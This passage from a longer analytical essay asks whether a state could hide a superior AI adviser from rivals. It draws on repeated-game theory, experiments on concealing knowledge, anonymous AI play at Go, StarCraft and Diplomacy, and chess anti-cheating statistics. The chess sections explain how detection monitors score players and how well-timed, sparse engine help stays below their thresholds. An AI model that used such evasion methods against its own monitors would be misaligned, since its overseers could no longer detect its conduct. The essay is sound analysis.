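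Bils and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption does not fit many cases, including the breaking of Enigma, and they plan to relax it in later work. Commanders without decrypts also act boldly and sometimes succeed by luck, so one well-placed convoy or bomber does not prove that a code has been broken. An AI adviser is similar, since governments made brilliant and reckless moves long before they had computers. In a model that allowed for this, the holder could act boldly several times before the rival became certain.

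The steep fall from 1/4 to c²/4 also applies only to an advantage that comes from predicting the rival, who can respond by misleading the AI adviser or acting at random. If the adviser is good at planning, logistics or seeing the long-term effects of a treaty, misleading it about the rival's intentions will do much less damage. If half of an adviser's value came from predicting the rival and half from these other skills, it would keep about 52% of the total after exposure if c were 0.2.

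The cost of misleading probably also varies. A government can easily make a false statement, but sending an army to the wrong place to fool an observer is expensive. At c = 0.6, the spy keeps 36% of its advantage after exposure. An adviser that relies on what rivals do should therefore keep more of its advantage after exposure than one that relies on what they say.

A rival sometimes gains when its intentions are known. Wang describes work by Solan and Yariv on one-off games in which a player can buy information about the other's move. A player who knows it is being spied on can commit to a move in advance, knowing that the spy will see the commitment and adjust. For example, a government that would fight over an island might be glad if its opponent's AI could tell that it was not bluffing. If such an adviser were exposed, the government's honest threats would be more effective.

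### Using only part of what one knows

The theory behind most of these models dates from the Cold War. Between 1965 and 1968, the mathematicians Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns studied the dynamics of arms control negotiations in which neither government knew the other's arsenal. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) summarises their question in terms that match the intelligence dilemma.

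In the basic version, which Aumann and Maschler set out, two players repeat the same game many times. One knows which of several possible games they are playing, while the other knows only the probability of each and has to learn from the informed player's moves. Unlike the target in the spy model, the uninformed player is sure from the start that the other side knows more, like a rival that already knows about an AI adviser and is trying to work out what it has concluded.

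Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, uses three small games to show that an informed player's best policy can be to use its information fully, partly or not at all. Each game has two equally likely possibilities, and the players care about their average result over a very long run. In the simplest game, the informed player has a move for each possibility that avoids any loss whatever the other player does. It should use its information openly, since the other player can't exploit what it learns. If it hid what it knew, it would lose 1/4 per round on average.

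A dispute over two islands illustrates the game that favours complete concealment. Only one island has oil, and only the holder knows which. In each round, the holder raids one island and the rival guards one. The holder gains 1 if it raids the oil island and finds it unguarded. If the holder always raids the oil island, the rival soon notices and guards that island forever, so the holder's average gain falls to zero. If the holder chooses by coin toss each time, it reveals nothing and averages 1/4.

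When the holder should use its information depends on how long the contest lasts. In a single round, it should go straight to the oil island, for an average gain of 1/2. If it knew there would be ten rounds, it could toss coins for nine and use its information in the last, for a total of 2.75 instead of 2.5. A state that knew when its AI lead would end could similarly hold back its adviser's most revealing ideas until just before then.

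In the remaining game, the rival can bet on either possibility or hedge. The holder gets nothing if the rival bets correctly and 4 if the rival bets wrongly. If the rival hedges, the holder wins 2 when its own move fits the truth and loses 2 otherwise. If the holder reveals everything, the rival bets correctly and the holder gets nothing. Ignoring the information also gains the holder nothing on average, because the rival hedges and the holder's moves fit the truth only half the time.

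The holder does best by revealing part of what it knows. At the start, it picks the fitting move with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4, then repeats that move forever. The rival becomes 75% sure of the truth. If the rival bets on that basis, it is wrong one time in four, which gives the holder an average of 1. If the rival hedges, the holder wins 2 three times in four and loses 2 one time in four, again averaging 1.

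Aumann and Maschler's general result covers all such games. Let p be the probability that the rival gives to one of the possibilities, and u(p) the average that the holder can get by ignoring its information when the rival believes p. By using some of its information, the holder can move the rival's belief to several values p₁, p₂ and so on with probabilities λ₁, λ₂ and so on, provided that these average out to p. The most it can guarantee in the long run is

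max Σ λₛu(pₛ), where Σ λₛpₛ = p.

In the betting game, u(1/2) is 0 but u(1/4) and u(3/4) are both 1, so splitting the rival's belief between those two values gives an average of 1. In the island game, u(p) = p(1 − p), which is highest at 1/2, so any movement in the rival's belief away from 1/2 lowers the holder's payoff.

The proof also shows that the holder has only a limited amount of information to reveal. If the rival starts at even odds, its belief can move by at most 5 percentage points per round on average over 100 rounds, and by at most half a point per round over 10,000. In a very long contest, the holder must therefore act most of the time as if it knew no more than the rival.

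This limit applies to a fixed secret, such as which island has oil. An AI adviser would keep drawing conclusions about new situations, so what a rival learned about one situation would often be useless in the next. But the rival could, over time, build up an estimate of how good the adviser is.

The basic model also lets the rival see the holder's moves but not the results. Li and Shamma (2017), in *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games*, give the example of a jammer who can see which channel a wireless network uses but not how much data gets through. But between states, the results of a treaty or a campaign often become public while the choices that led to them stay secret. A rival in the island game that could see the oil being pumped would learn the truth much faster.

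Leaders might also find the best policy hard to accept. In the betting game, the holder has to deliberately make the wrong move one time in four and then stick to it. A threshold rule lets leaders give up only small opportunities. A prime minister could more easily explain ignoring good advice on a minor fishing dispute than drawing lots over a major one.

### What bystanders learn

A state deals with many others at once, and its moves against one can inform another. Pahl (2023), in *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-Sum Games*, gives the example of the United States, Russia and Iran. The United States may want to conceal the exact size of its arsenal from Russia while revealing it to Iran to strengthen its bargaining position. If Russia can watch the negotiations with Iran, the United States cannot easily do both.

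In Pahl's example, the holder plays the island game against one opponent and the betting game against another, and the same fact decides which possibility is true in both. If the opponents could not watch each other's games, the holder would get 1/4 from the island game and 1 from the betting game. But the first opponent can watch the betting game, so when the holder leaks some information there, the first opponent's belief also moves to 1/4 or 3/4. The holder's average from the island game then falls from 1/4 to 3/16, and the first opponent gains from a game it did not play.

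Here the loss is only 5% of the total. Pahl proves that under certain conditions the holder can avoid such losses entirely, in an equilibrium where all three players follow a predetermined sequence of moves and punish anyone who departs from it. This equilibrium would be hard to reach in practice, since the opponents would have to follow a sequence that suits the holder. Pahl also gives an example in which no equilibrium lets the holder recover everything.

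With an AI adviser, spillover mostly gives the rival more evidence. The rival in the earlier example responded after seventeen successes. If it saw two a year in its own dealings with the holder, it would need more than eight years to see that many. If it also saw two a year in the holder's dealings with each of nine other states, and these were equally informative, it would need about ten months. A holder that is careful only with its main rival may therefore gain little, because the rival can also watch it negotiate with other states.

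Spillover can also occur between states that hold the same secret. Wang points out that when several players know of the same flaw in a system, each has a reason to exploit it before the others do, although they would all be better off if everyone held back. If several states had equally good AI advisers, the boldest would reveal what such advisers could do, and the more cautious states would lose part of their secret too.

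Being watched can sometimes help the informed side. Pahl cites work by Huangfu and Liu on a seller who knows the quality of its goods and sells in two markets. Buyers in each market can see what happened in the other, and under certain assumptions this reduces the harm caused by their suspicion that the goods are poor. A state whose past agreements had visibly worked out well for its partners could benefit in the same way.

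### Refusing to deal with a better-advised state

A state that knows its rival has a superior adviser may refuse to make any deals. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a similar result about traders in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). Suppose that traders start with the same beliefs and have already made every exchange that benefits them all. If some of them then receive private information, it will not by itself lead to new trade, as long as the traders' willingness to trade would be common knowledge. The other side would infer from an offer based on private information that accepting it would be a mistake.

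Suppose a state with an AI adviser wants to buy an oil field from its neighbour. The field is worth the same to both, and any value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The adviser knows the true value, while the neighbour knows only that the average is 50. The buyer would offer 50 only if the field were worth more than 50, in which case its average value would be 75, so the neighbour would lose on average by accepting. The same is true at every price below 100, so the neighbour should refuse all such offers.

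Trade becomes possible again if the field is worth more to the buyer than to the neighbour, perhaps because the buyer has better drilling equipment. Suppose the buyer can get 50% more out of any field than the neighbour can. At a fixed price of 75, it will buy any field worth more than 50 to the neighbour. Those fields are worth 75 to the neighbour on average, so the neighbour breaks even at that price, and sales are possible at 75 or more. But at those prices the buyer will not want any field worth less than 50 to the neighbour. The adviser's superior knowledge therefore keeps at least half the fields unsold, even though both sides could have gained from every sale.

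Many bargains between states are like this. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes Thomas Schelling's view of bargaining as one where each side wants the best terms it can get, but any agreement is better for both than none. Suppose two countries are fighting over territory worth 100. Each expects to end up with half of it and would lose 10 by continuing the war, so each would do better to accept anything above 40 than to keep fighting. If one has an AI that haggles extremely well, the other may get only 41, but it should still sign.

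The refusal argument applies again if the AI is also better at predicting the war. The state it advises would then offer 41 when it expected to do badly by fighting, and would keep fighting when it expected to win. The other side would therefore take an offer of peace as a sign that it could get more than 41 by fighting. An adviser that is only better at bargaining reduces the other side's share of the gains, but one that knows more about what the bargain is worth can lead the other side to refuse an agreement that both sides need.

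Axelrod and Schelling both suggested carrying out a large agreement in small steps to guard against cheating. Small steps would also limit how much a less well-informed state can lose before it discovers that the terms are bad. They would help less against a plan whose harmful effects appeared only after the last step.

Refusal may also build up slowly. Wang notes that the United States' power to impose sanctions is no secret, but that overusing it leads adversaries to separate their economies from the American one. Similarly, other states might gradually stop dealing with a state known for coming out ahead in every negotiation and turn to other partners.

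This gives a holder a reason to hide its AI adviser even from friendly states that would never try to steal or copy it. But other states will refuse agreements because of what they believe, whether or not it is true. A state with no superior adviser could lose agreements because its partners assumed it had one, without the adviser's benefits to make up for the loss.

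## Laboratory experiments on hiding what one knows

In many of the models, a holder does best by holding back, but real people may not manage this when they could gain immediately. Lee (2023), in *Feigning Ignorance for Long-Term Gains*, tested this with a two-stage game of hide-and-seek. In each stage, a hider picks a hiding place and a seeker tries to pick the same one. A match benefits the seeker and harms the hider. Some seekers can spy on the hider's choice before making their own, and the hider does not know whether its opponent can. After the first stage, the hider decides whether to play the second.

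According to Wang, a spying seeker should take a match in the first stage if it pays well. If it pays little, the spy should behave like an ordinary seeker and wait for the second stage. Suppose, for illustration, that there are four hiding places and that half of all seekers are spies. If every spy matched at once, a match would raise the hider's suspicion from 50% to 80%, and the hider could easily decide to leave. A miss would clear the seeker completely, so a spy who missed on purpose could be sure of a match in the second stage if the hider stayed.

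A substantial share of the spies in Lee's experiment failed to hold back, even though doing so would have earned them more and they predicted the hiders' suspicion largely correctly. Some people were much better at feigning ignorance than others, and practice helped only moderately. The hiders formed accurate beliefs about the seekers and mostly made the best response. The spies' behavior suggests that leaders with an AI adviser might take the immediate gain even if they knew exactly how suspicious their rival was.

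### How restraint varies with its price

*Using or Hiding Private Information* (Jacquemet and Koessler, 2011) reports an earlier experiment that measured how far people hold back as revealing a secret does them more harm. Pairs of people in Strasbourg played several of Aumann and Maschler's games, each lasting one to five rounds. One was the island game with its payoffs multiplied by ten. In that game, a player who goes straight to the oil island earns 2.5 points more in the first round than one who tosses a coin until the last round. Against an alert opponent, however, that player earns 5 points less in the later rounds of a two-round game and 12.5 less in those of a five-round game.

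Thirty-three pairs played this game. The table shows the share of informed players who made the revealing move, which in the island story means raiding the island that has oil.

| Length of game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 89% | 98% | | | |
| 3 rounds | 79% | 87% | 95% | | |
| 4 rounds | 73% | 73% | 89% | 98% | |
| 5 rounds | 58% | 71% | 74% | 85% | 98% |

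In rounds before the last, the best policy is to make this move about half the time. In a comparison group where nobody knew the secret, players made it in 49% to 57% of first rounds. Informed players came close to that rate only at the start of the longest games, where they had the most to lose by revealing the secret. An opponent who knew how often informed players made the move would have been 89% sure of the secret after the first round of a two-round game, but only 58% sure after the first round of a five-round game. Jacquemet and Koessler note that Nick Feltovich had already found the same overuse of information in a two-round version of the game.

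The informed players lost surprisingly few points through these leaks. In five-round games they averaged 2.65 points a round, compared with 3.07 for the best possible play and 1 for complete openness against an alert opponent. In three-round games they did slightly better than the theory predicts, though the difference could easily be due to chance. One reason they lost so little is that their opponents did not fully exploit what they saw. The opponents averaged 7.8 points after a run of mostly revealing moves, when guessing correctly every time would have given them 10, and 4.0 after a run of mostly misleading moves.

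In the version published in 2013, Jacquemet and Koessler acknowledge that the value of the secret did not always match the theory. But players who knew the secret did better than players who did not, even when they handled it badly. In the five-round games, players who did not know the secret averaged 2.10.

Informed players had no such trouble when openness was the best policy. In one such game, they used their information at least 94% of the time. They also did well in a version of the betting game in which an informed player in a long contest should use its information three times in four. In games of three or more rounds, they used it between 66% and 89% of the time before the last round. This may overstate their skill, because they used their information at similar rates in the island game, where doing so was usually a mistake.

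The players also had little reason to try hard. They earned one euro per point, averaged over three games chosen at random, so the shortfall in the two-round games was worth about 60 cents. Larger stakes might make leaders more careful, but would also make the immediate gain more tempting. Governments have an advantage over people playing alone because they can agree on a threshold in advance and assign someone to enforce it. An AI adviser could also warn that a good move would look suspicious, but leaders would still have to be willing to forgo it.

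### Pretending not to know

A holder that passes up an opportunity must also look as if it never knew the opportunity existed. Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, studied how well people can do this in online versions of Battleship and Hangman. In Battleship, 500 people searched a five-by-five grid for three hidden ships. In Hangman, 501 people guessed letters to reveal a hidden word. Each person played five ordinary games and five in which the solution stayed on the screen while they tried to play as if they had not seen it. The instructions promised a bonus for games that resembled genuine ones, and players lost nothing by guessing wrong while pretending. The experiments therefore tested only skill at pretending, whereas Lee's game also tested whether people would give something up.

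Most people were good at pretending not to know the answer. Mazor and colleagues excluded twenty Battleship players who sank every ship without a miss. The others needed an average of 16.1 guesses when pretending and 15.9 when playing normally. In Hangman, words that took more guesses in normal play also took more when people pretended, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Normal players were slowest when they were moderately unsure of the answer, and pretenders slowed down at the same points.

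Pretenders did much worse when they had to work out which ideas would have occurred to them if they had not known the answer. In one Hangman game, players saw a six-letter fruit with A as its second, fourth and sixth letters. 90% of those playing normally guessed B or N, the missing letters of BANANA, compared with only 29% of pretenders who knew that the answer was PAPAYA. Many pretenders avoided P, apparently aware that PAPAYA was hard to guess, but did not realise that they would have thought of BANANA.

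Leaders who had read an AI adviser's plan would have a similar problem. To disguise the AI's influence, they would need to know what they would have done without it, but a plan that seems obvious once they have read it might never have occurred to them or their staff.

### What the judges missed

After playing, the same people watched replays of other players' games and tried to tell which were pretence. They were right 51% of the time in both games, no better than chance. People who were good at fooling the judges were no better than others at spotting pretence, so a government skilled at hiding its own secrets may not be skilled at noticing a rival's.

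Mazor and colleagues then gave the task to a simple classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell two groups apart. It used only three measures: the player's typical decision time, how good the guesses were for someone who did not know the answer, and how many guesses made no sense for such a person. It was right 72% of the time in Battleship and 60% in Hangman.

In Hangman, pretenders typically chose their first letter after 3.3 seconds, while real players, who had to think about it, took 5.0 seconds. Pretenders also guessed less sensibly than real players, averaging 2.8 wrong guesses per game compared with 1.9, so they exaggerated their ignorance. A state that made the same mistake would give up more good opportunities than it needed to.

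The classifier's two scores are not directly comparable, because in Battleship it had to pick the pretender from a pair, while in Hangman it had to judge one game at a time, which is harder. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, 72% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 66% on single games. At that accuracy, one verdict of pretence would raise a rival's estimate of the odds of pretence from 1:20 to only about 1:10.

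Separate analyses found signs of pretence that the classifier did not use. In Battleship, real players made successful guesses about 0.11 seconds faster than unsuccessful ones, and pretenders exaggerated this difference to 0.29 seconds. Hangman pretenders did not exaggerate in this way, so a rival could not count on finding this sign in a different setting.

Pretenders in both games also varied too little from one game to the next. The standard deviation of the number of misses was 1.61 for pretenders and 2.60 for real players in Battleship, and 1.53 and 2.65 in Hangman. Pretenders avoided very lucky and very unlucky games, and tended to repeat the same sequence of guesses. Mazor and colleagues think that pretenders were acting out a typical game. Someone who always does this produces an atypical record, because real records include extremes.

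The judges could not have noticed this, because each replay they saw came from a different player. A rival that watches the same state for years has a better chance. Suppose misses follow a bell curve in each group, with the same average but the two different standard deviations from Battleship. If a player is pretending, a rival that starts with odds of 1 to 20 that the player is doing so would typically need about 18 games to reach even odds from the spread of misses alone.

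A state that hid its AI adviser by aiming for an ordinary success rate could make the same mistake. It might lose one small dispute every year and never have a long run of failures or successes. Choosing its failures at random would avoid this regularity, but some of them would then come in important disputes.

### Reading results and reading style

Lee's hiders, unlike the judges, could reason from results, since a seeker who had just found them was more likely to be a spy. This may explain why the hiders' beliefs were accurate while the judges failed. In Battleship, the pretenders' results were nearly the same as everyone else's, so the judges had to rely on how they played. By analogy, a rival might judge quite well from a state's successes whether it has a hidden advantage, but learn little from its leaders' manner unless it measures their behaviour systematically. The hiders were also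 playing a game designed to allow spying, and a government that has never considered that its rival might have a superior AI adviser may not do as well.

Measuring behaviour would be much harder with governments than with Battleship players. The classifier learned from games that Mazor and colleagues already knew to be genuine or pretended, but nobody has a set of government decisions labelled by whether an AI secretly advised on them. In chess, by contrast, investigators can compare a suspect's moves with a chess program's. Two foreign policy crises also have much less in common than two games of Battleship, so a rival would struggle to tell how much variation is normal.

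The pretenders were also amateurs. In Hangman, they had one practice round and played for a one-dollar bonus. A government could spend months preparing a deception and have its own statisticians check the record for the same signs. If it knew that a rival was measuring its timing, it could correct that fairly easily, but it might not know what else the rival was measuring.

The most important difference is that the pretenders were hiding a known answer, while a state with an AI adviser is hiding a better way of reasoning. Its leaders do not know in advance how a crisis will end. Some of the AI's advice will be wrong, and these genuine failures add some of the natural variation that the pretenders' games lacked. Leaders are also not pretending when they set the AI's advice aside and follow a plan their human advisers had already made. Such a decision has the ordinary strengths and weaknesses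 of human judgement.

But a better way of reasoning also affects more of what a state does. A Battleship player has to hide the positions of three ships for a few minutes. Leaders who consult an AI every day would have to watch for its influence in trade talks, military deployments and budgets, even where nobody had thought there was anything to hide.

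## Whether observers can tell that a machine is behind good decisions

Between 2016 and 2022, three AI systems played anonymously online against people. Their opponents soon recognised two of them as machines but barely suspected the third.

### Three anonymous players

At the end of December 2016, an account called Master began beating professionals at the board game Go, first on a Korean server and then on a Chinese one. Bambusch (2017), in *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo*, counted 60 wins and no losses, all in fast games. Its victims included Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. The one game it failed to win was against Chen Yaoye, whose computer disconnected after a few moves, according to Dou (2017), in *Is AlphaGo the Master?*

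Dou reported that by Master's fiftieth win, almost everyone agreed it was an AI. Its winning streak and its speed were two of the reasons. Yu Bin, the coach of China's national team, argued that only a robot could move about every five seconds, Quartz reported. Master also played around ten games a day with hardly any rest. According to a Wall Street Journal account excerpted by HPCwire (2017), some of Master's moves looked foolish but led to victory.

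People disagreed about whose AI Master was. Ali Jabarin, a European professional, was certain that it was an AI but unsure whether it was AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol earlier in 2016. Kotaku Australia, which reported his view, also noted signs of human involvement, such as a polite message declining a match. Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* reported that many observers suspected a rival team was behind Master. On 4 January, Google's DeepMind announced that Master was a new version of AlphaGo.

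In July 2019, another DeepMind system, AlphaStar, joined the European servers of StarCraft II, a video game in which players build bases and fight in real time. Blizzard, the game's maker, told players in advance that AlphaStar would play anonymously. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe tests of three successive versions over a total of 360 games. The final version won 61 of its 90 games and ranked above 99.8% of players.

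Players caught the middle version. After 50 games, some noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Replays also showed actions that a person would find extremely difficult. Gong (2019), in *Where's AlphaStar?*, reported that the suspected accounts had won 53, 53 and 52 of their 60 games, and that their replays contained none of the "control groups" that people use to command several units at once. The accounts often wished their opponents good luck, but players still suspected them. DeepMind then began switching accounts regularly.

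Meta's AI Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy against 82 people in an online league in 2022. In this seven-player board game of conquest, players negotiate, write their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. Cicero's average score of 25.8% was more than twice its opponents' 12.4%, and it came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. No message during a game showed that anyone thought they were dealing with a machine. One player said after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the other players did not realize that it was.

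Master's sixty straight wins were strong evidence on their own that it was a machine. Even someone who won 90% of games against such opponents would win sixty in a row only about once in 560 attempts. AlphaStar's and Cicero's results were within human range. AlphaStar was in the top 0.5% on a server with 90,000 players when it was spotted, so hundreds of people ranked as high. Players recognized it by its matching accounts and the way it controlled its units. Cicero sometimes contradicted its own plans, but its developers suspected that this went unnoticed because people playing against the clock make similar mistakes.

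The opponents' expectations also differed. StarCraft players knew that AlphaStar was somewhere on the server, and Go players knew that a program had recently beaten a champion. The Diplomacy website told its users that it took part in AI research and that they could play against AI agents in certain game modes, but nobody told Cicero's opponents that a machine was in their games. Machines that could negotiate in ordinary language were also still new. A government today would probably be more suspicious than Cicero's opponents were.

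A state with an AI adviser is more like Cicero than Master, because its leaders act at human speed and its successes will not look like Master's sixty straight wins. It could still give itself away, as AlphaStar did, through something unrelated to the quality of its decisions, such as the timing of its replies to several governments.

Cicero's developers had a practical reason for not telling players which games it was in. When they had earlier tested an agent in a version of Diplomacy without messages, several players said they had tried to identify the machine so they could attack it, though they often failed to tell it from the other players. Their attempts still suggest that a state with an AI adviser could become a target before anyone had shown that the adviser was any good.

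### How chess officials catch cheats

Chess is a closer parallel, because a chess cheat is usually a person who secretly takes a machine's advice. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) reports that Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules, though this figure does not show how many cheats go undetected.

Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, describe the standard test, which Kenneth Regan developed and the international chess federation uses. For each position, Regan's model estimates the probability r that a player of a given strength would choose the move that a chess program, or engine, considers best. The probability is high when one move is obviously better than the rest and low when several are nearly as good. If M is the number of times the player actually chose the engine's move, the test score is

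z = (M − Σrᵢ) / √Σrᵢ(1 − rᵢ).

The top of the fraction is the number of matches above the model's prediction, and the bottom is the typical size of chance variation. Suppose r is 0.5 in each of 400 positions. The model predicts 200 matches, give or take 10, so a player with 240 has a z of 4, which is roughly the level at which officials flag a player. A similar score compares the total size of the player's errors with the model's prediction for that rating.

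The threshold is high because officials check so many players. An honest player reaches a z of 3 by luck about once in 740 tests, so 10,000 tests would produce 13 or 14 false alarms. With a threshold of 4, the expected number is about 0.3.

### Help on a few moves

A cheat who rarely uses the engine can gain a lot without raising this score much. Keren had two copies of the chess engine Stockfish play each other at the level of an ordinary club player, and let a version stronger than the world champion choose a few moves for White. With no help, White scored an average of 0.515, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. One well-chosen move raised White's average to 0.705, and two raised it to 0.822.

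Choosing the right moment accounted for nearly all the gain. One engine move at a random point averaged only 0.512, and five averaged 0.585. In Keren's best method for a single move, which resembles Axelrod's threshold rule, the helper steps in only if the gain from helping now exceeds the expected gain from waiting by a set margin.

Help on one move per game adds at most one match per game to the cheat's record. If each game has 40 relevant moves and r is 0.5 for each, the z-score will not typically reach 4 until the cheat has played at least 160 games. The cheat's results would be more revealing: with scores of 0.705 instead of 0.515, a similar test on results alone would reach 4 after about 110 games, or fewer if many were draws. But officials could not treat better results as proof, since honest players also improve.

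Keren has not yet tested the method on people, and a strong player presumably gains less from one engine move than a club player does. Unlike a chess cheat, who can see that a position is critical, governments often learn only later which of their decisions mattered most.

The best figures on current detection rates come from simulations. Turk and Polson used artificial games because labelled cases of real cheating are scarce and often disputed. They simulated matches of 40 games with 40 moves each, in which the cheat took help after the hardest positions. Their monitor almost never caught cheats who took help on five or fewer moves per game. It caught 15% of those who took help on eight moves, 79% on twelve and all on twenty.

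Turk and Polson's monitor measures when a player is accurate as well as how often. Honest players tend to make worse moves as positions get harder, while a cheat who consults an engine in hard positions may make better ones. In one test, Turk and Polson rearranged the moves of simulated honest games so that the best moves went with the hardest positions. Regan's score did not change, so it could not distinguish the rearranged games from the originals. The new measure ranked a rearranged game as more suspicious than an honest one about 75% of the time, and the monitor caught 61% of these cheats within 40 games.

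The new measure did little better than chance against a cheat who took slight help on every move, whereas a measure based on overall accuracy caught that cheat every time. A detector that combined both measures ranked the cheat's game as more suspicious at least 94% of the time against either kind of cheat. These results depend heavily on how Turk and Polson modeled cheating. In their basic model, a good move comes one turn after a hard position. Their formula for timing weights each move by the difficulty of the positions before and after it but leaves out the position in which the player made it. A cheat who got help exactly when it was needed might therefore escape detection.

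A rival could apply the same idea to a government by checking whether its decisions had started to improve most in the hardest cases. But governments give their hardest problems to their best people, so this pattern would be weaker evidence of an AI than it is in chess.

### When people can reject the advice

In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) studied people who were free to ignore an AI, so their experiment comes closest to the situation of a leader with an AI adviser. They turned Cicero into an adviser and gave it to some of the 41 people playing in twelve games of Diplomacy. On each turn, a player randomly received no advice, suggested moves, suggested messages to other players, or both kinds of suggestion.

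Players rejected most of the advice. Novices accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves and 6.3% of the suggested messages, while experienced players accepted 6.4% and 3.4%. Yet players made the largest gains on turns when they received both suggested moves and suggested messages, and novices with advice did about as well as experienced players. Receiving only suggested messages was associated with slightly worse results. The effects were small, and twelve games are too few to measure them precisely.

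Gu and colleagues conclude that reading advice can help even players who don't follow it. Players also reworded suggestions or used only parts of them. In one game, a player had just captured Warsaw from Russia, and the AI suggested sending Russia an evasive reply. The player ignored the suggestion and asked Turkey for military support, which let the player keep the city.

This would complicate detecting an AI adviser by the chess method. A rival with a copy of the adviser could compare its recommendations with what the leaders did. If the leaders behaved like the experienced players, the rival would find few exact matches, even if the advice had shaped their thinking. The rival would also find matches that the advice had not caused. Novices' initial plans for a turn shared an average of 80% of their moves with the AI's suggestions, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that the two were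 already thinking alike.

The experiment measured whether advice helped players, but not whether their opponents could tell who was receiving it. Repeating the experiment and asking opponents to guess who had advice would come closer than any of these studies to answering the question for states.

### How much evidence a rival needs

If an AI adviser raises the share of a state's decisions that succeed from 50% to 65%, each success is 1.3 times as probable with the adviser as without it, and each failure is 0.7 times as probable. After each decision, a rival should multiply its odds that the adviser exists by the corresponding likelihood ratio. The earlier example, in which seventeen successes in a row persuaded a rival to respond, made detection easier because it included no failures.

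If the adviser exists, the logarithm of the rival's odds grows on average by

c = 0.65 ln 1.3 + 0.35 ln 0.7 ≈ 0.0457

per decision. Turk and Polson estimate the time to detection by dividing the logarithm of the required increase in evidence by this kind of growth rate, and their simulations of blatant cheating matched the estimate closely. A rival that starts at even odds and wants to reach 20 to 1 therefore needs about ln 20/0.0457, or 66, independent decisions. If it starts at 1 to 100, it needs about ln 2,000/0.0457, or 166.

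These are averages. Even after 66 decisions by a state that has the adviser, there is about a one in eight chance that the record will leave a rival no more suspicious than at the start.

The rival must observe many more decisions if the improvement it sees is smaller. By Gans's formula, leaders who follow the AI only 40% of the time would succeed 56% of the time instead of 65%. If the rival also misjudges one result in five, counting some failures as successes and some successes as failures, the improvement it sees shrinks further.

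| What the rival observes | Apparent success rate with the adviser | Decisions needed from even odds | Decisions needed from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders always follow the advice, and the rival judges every result correctly | 65% | 66 | 166 |
| The rival misjudges one result in five | 59% | 184 | 467 |
| Leaders follow the advice 40% of the time | 56% | 415 | 1,053 |
| Both | 53.6% | about 1,150 | about 2,930 |

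The apparent rate without the adviser is 50% in every row. The number of decisions the rival needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the improvement, so halving the improvement makes that number about four times as large.

A single unusual act can provide much more evidence than an ordinary success. Suppose a government with the AI adviser would choose a certain move 90% of the time, and a government without it only 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 90, so seeing the move once gives a rival as much evidence as about 98 ordinary decisions. If the rival had put the odds that the government has the adviser at 1 to 100, they would now be almost even.

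Turk and Polson show a similar effect in one simulated chess match. Their monitor multiplies a running score after each game and flags the player when the score reaches 100, which happened in the tenth game. Two games each multiplied the score by almost 18, while the other eight together cut it nearly in half.

The best-known example of such a move is one AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, reports that AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose it, based on 30 million moves by expert players. No comparable collection of decisions exists for foreign policy, so a rival could only guess how unlikely a government would have been to make the same move without an AI.

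An odd move would be weaker evidence of an AI if leaders often rejected advice to make such moves, or if the rival had gone looking for oddities. If leaders followed such advice only one time in ten and otherwise acted like a government without an AI, the likelihood ratio would fall from 90 to about 10. A government without an AI that makes 200 decisions should make about two that are unusual enough to occur only once in a hundred decisions, so a rival that searches the whole record will probably find something strange. Regan warns of the same problem in chess, where officials who scan enough players will eventually find an innocent one who looks suspicious.

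### Why governments are harder to read than chess players

Chess officials can collect hundreds of comparable moves from a few tournaments. A rival that saw ten comparable decisions by a government each year would need almost seven years to see 66 and almost seventeen to see 166. The decisions also might not be independent. A state that persuades an important ally to change sides may win several disputes as a result, and a rival that counted each win separately would overestimate the evidence.

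A chess game produces an undisputed result the same day, but a treaty may take ten years to prove good or bad, and historians may still disagree. The rival would have to revise its count of successes as opinions changed. Some outcomes might become clear only after the rival had built an equally good AI.

Regan's model also works because investigators know every move the player could have made. A rival rarely knows which options a cabinet considered, or what the leaders would have done without the AI. If a state settles a trade dispute on good terms, the AI may have proposed them, or the leaders may have rejected a better proposal from the AI and followed their own officials.

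Even strong evidence that a government's decisions have improved would not show why. A spy in the rival's foreign ministry might raise the success rate from 50% to 65%, just as an AI adviser might. Every success would then be equally probable under both explanations, so the rival could not distinguish them by counting successes and would have to look at the kind of success. If the state keeps anticipating decisions that the rival made in secret, a spy is more likely. If it makes unusually good use of public information, better judgement is more likely, though this could come from a new foreign minister as easily as from an AI.

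Chess also shows how a winning streak can lead to a false accusation. In November 2023, after Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top five players, had scored 45.5 out of 46 in online blitz games, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik suggested that the streak was too improbable to have been achieved honestly. Turk and Polson call this the prosecutor's fallacy, which means treating a rare result as evidence of guilt without considering how probable the alternatives are. Chess.com had produced nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating. A statistical analysis that Polson co-wrote put the probability of his innocence at about 99.6%. A government that made Kramnik's mistake might spend heavily to counter an AI adviser that did not exist.

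### If the advantage is modest

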